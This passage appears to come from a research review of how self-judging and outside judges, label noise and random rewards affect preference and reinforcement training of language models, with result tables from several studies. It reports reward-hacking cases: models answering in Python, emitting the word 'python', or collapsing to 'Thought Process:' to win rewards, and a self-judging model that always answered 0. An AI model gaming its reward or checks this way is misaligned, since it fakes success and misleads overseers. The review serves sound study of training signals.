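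The method first trained an SFT version of Mistral-7B with DPO on 2,000 labeled pairs from UltraFeedback. In each of three further rounds, the model wrote two answers to each new prompt, and its implicit reward determined which answer was labeled as preferred. The method also softened the labels on the least certain 10% of pairs.

| Judge over three rounds | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled |
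|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| The model, prompted | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| PairRM, an outside reward model | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| The model, implicit verdict | 21.1% | 15.4% |

The implicit verdict beats the outside judge by nearly 12 points on the raw win rate, but by only 3.5 points with length controlled. Softening the labels accounts for about 1 point of either figure. For a closer comparison, Kim and colleagues took the model after the first round and trained it for one more round with different judges, without softened labels:

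| Judge for one round | Win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Implicit, relative to the SFT model | 19.6% | 15.1% |
| Implicit, relative to the previous round's model | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| PairRM | 13.7% | 13.6% |
| The answer's probability alone | 12.4% | 12.8% |

The best and worst judges differ by 2.3 points in length-controlled win rate, and even the worst improved the model by about 2 points. The worst judge rates more probable answers higher, as the proofs about sharpening do. It probably favors short answers, since every extra token lowers an answer's probability, and this may be why the raw win rate of the model trained with it hardly changed.

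Kim and colleagues think PairRM falls behind because it stays fixed while the model's answers drift away from those PairRM was trained on. The implicit judge changes with the model, but it was also trained on 2,000 outside labels. When the researchers used an instruction-tuned Mistral without those labels, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 10.1% to 11.6%.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a separate judge is better than an implicit one. But their two judges learned from the same pairs, whereas PairRM had learned from other data. They added a single-score output to one copy of Pythia, a small open model, and trained another copy with ordinary DPO. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the true preferences. The scoring copy matched those preferences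 more closely and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 answers.

The scoring copy's probabilities then served as labels for DPO, so a pair might count as 70% in favor of one answer instead of 100%. Without any new data, the trained model beat the starting model's answers 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.6% for ordinary DPO. The results were worse when an implicit judge supplied the probabilities instead.

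They argue that this is because the single-score output has far less freedom to fit noise. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, that output has about 2,000 parameters, while the output layer that DPO relies on has 103 million. When they assigned the training labels at random, DPO memorized them almost perfectly, but the scoring model couldn't fit them at all.

So the two papers are compatible. A separate judge learns more from a given set of labels, but a judge that comes from elsewhere and stays fixed may be less suited to judging the model's answers.

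### Adding a self-judge to an outside judge

Self-judgments can also correct an outside judge. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.2 3B both write prompts and answer them. A separate reward model scored the answers. The prompt-writing role received a higher reward when the answers scored badly, so its prompts got harder.

With one older reward model, the answering role exploited a loophole by replying to most requests in Python. Kuba and colleagues then added a second reward, a score out of 7 from a frozen copy of the starting model, which kept the training working as intended. With a better reward model, they measured how much the self-judge contributed, using the win rate against the starting model. Ties are counted separately, so the starting model would score about 33% against itself.

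| | Without self-reward | With self-reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training from the starting model | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Training from a model that already scored 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

The self-judge made almost no difference in the first case and added 3.1 points in the second, about 25 of AlpacaEval's 805 questions. That is only suggestive, since Kuba and colleagues seem to have trained each version once. Some of the benefit may also come from better prompts, because two of the self-reward's seven points are for a clear instruction and the prompt-writing role shares in the reward.

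### Verdicts that are nearly random

To know how much a judge contributes, one would like to compare it with a judge that knows nothing. The expected result is simple if the errors are random. As before, a verdict accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. With r equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is:

$$b + (a-b)\,r$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant b and leaves the correct signal multiplied by a − b. The same difference appears in the formula for the generation-verification gap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, uses a − b to organize the evidence. Training should improve the model more slowly as a − b shrinks, stall when it reaches zero, and make the model worse when it is negative.

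Some models tolerate a surprising amount of noise in their rewards. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions reduced a − b to 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. The low starting score suggests that much of the gain came from learning to present answers properly. When the rewards for half the questions were reversed, the model learned nothing. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower progress.

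For preference pairs, Wenbo Zhang and colleagues came close to a random control by flipping labels. Even the unflipped labels disagreed with the gold model's ranking about 30% of the time, because they sampled each label from the gold model's probabilities. The second column of the table accounts for this disagreement. The other columns show how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement.

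| Labels flipped | Labels that match the gold ranking | DPO on stored pairs | Three rounds with a judge trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 70% | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| 30% | about 58% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| 45% | about 52% | 52.1% | 16.8% |

When 52% of the labels were right, DPO produced almost no improvement, so pairs and the DPO loss don't produce a gain by themselves in this setting. When 58% were right, it produced more than half of the improvement it made with the unflipped labels.

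In the last column, a judge trained on nearly random labels made the model far worse than no training at all. Random errors in stored labels largely cancel out across many pairs, but a trained judge makes the same kind of mistake every time. When this judge picked the best and worst of eight answers, it probably selected for whatever irrelevant feature it had learned to favor.

Another useful control, which none of these experiments included, would be to label pairs by length alone. This would show how much of a judge's benefit a word counter could provide. Geng and colleagues' models changed drastically when trained to prefer more headings, so training on length-only labels would almost certainly make answers longer and might well raise the raw win rate. The length-controlled win rate would therefore be the informative result.

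### Random rewards on Qwen

The best-known test of a judge with no information about correctness is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned rewards at random. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards came from an answer key.

This is puzzling because a random reward is unrelated to the answer, so the updates should cancel out on average, as they do for SPIN's rejected answers. Part of the explanation is that GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability. This limit, called clipping, cuts off some updates and not others, so they no longer cancel exactly. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is and provides no information about which answers are right. Less variety can still raise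 accuracy if the model's most probable approach is usually a good one.

One of the two main replies to this result is that Qwen2.5 may have seen the MATH-500 problems during pretraining, so almost any training could bring back memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* counters that none of its own training datasets is among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That makes it somewhat less likely that the model had already seen the paper's training problems, but it doesn't rule out that the model had seen the test problems.

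The other reply is that the effect depends on the model family, since random rewards did much less for Llama and OLMo models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that it also varies within a family. Two versions of OLMo-2 changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the prompts were strings of random tokens, the effect also depended on whether they came with an instruction to solve a math problem. According to the paper, a prompt can call up a useful behavior the model already has, and some random updates happen to reinforce it.

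In Shao and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-Math, rewarding correct answers raised the score 7.7 points more than rewarding answers at random, which is about a quarter of the total gain. A result on this model therefore needs a random-reward run for comparison.

### How accurate a verdict has to be

In principle, any judge that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones is better than a random one, but the accuracy needed for training to help depends on the setting. Labels that were right 58% of the time clearly helped DPO in the Pythia experiment, while a vote that was right about 78% of the time produced no dependable gain from SFT on AIME.

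Accuracy alone is also a poor guide. In another test, Wenbo Zhang and colleagues took a language model's preferences as the truth and trained on probabilities from three different judges:

| Judge | Accuracy | Trained model preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring model | 82.4% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B, trained to judge | 68.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-2B, prompted | 52.2% | 70.4% |

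The prompted judge was barely more accurate than chance, yet training on its judgments produced three quarters of the gain from the best judge. Training on flipped labels with about the same accuracy had produced almost no gain. One possible reason is that the judge gave probabilities, so it could be confident on the pairs it got right and close to 50% on the rest. Another is that a language model also supplied the "true" preferences, and the two models may have had similar preferences that the accuracy figure doesn't capture.

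The kind of mistake a judge makes can matter more than how often it makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks in which the check accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to produce the word, and its solve rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When a different trigger got false acceptances only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

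Whether the model judges itself seems to matter less than these properties. In Fang and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the model's own majority vote matched the answer key. Kim and colleagues' implicit self-judge did better than an outside reward model. Outside judges can also fail badly. In one run that Gupta and Joshi report, 94% of a model's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:" because an outside judge accepted those words as a correct answer.

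Self-judging does carry one extra risk because training changes the judge along with the answers. The model that always answered 0 would have scored close to nothing if graded against an answer key. It scored well only because its own answers also determined what counted as correct.
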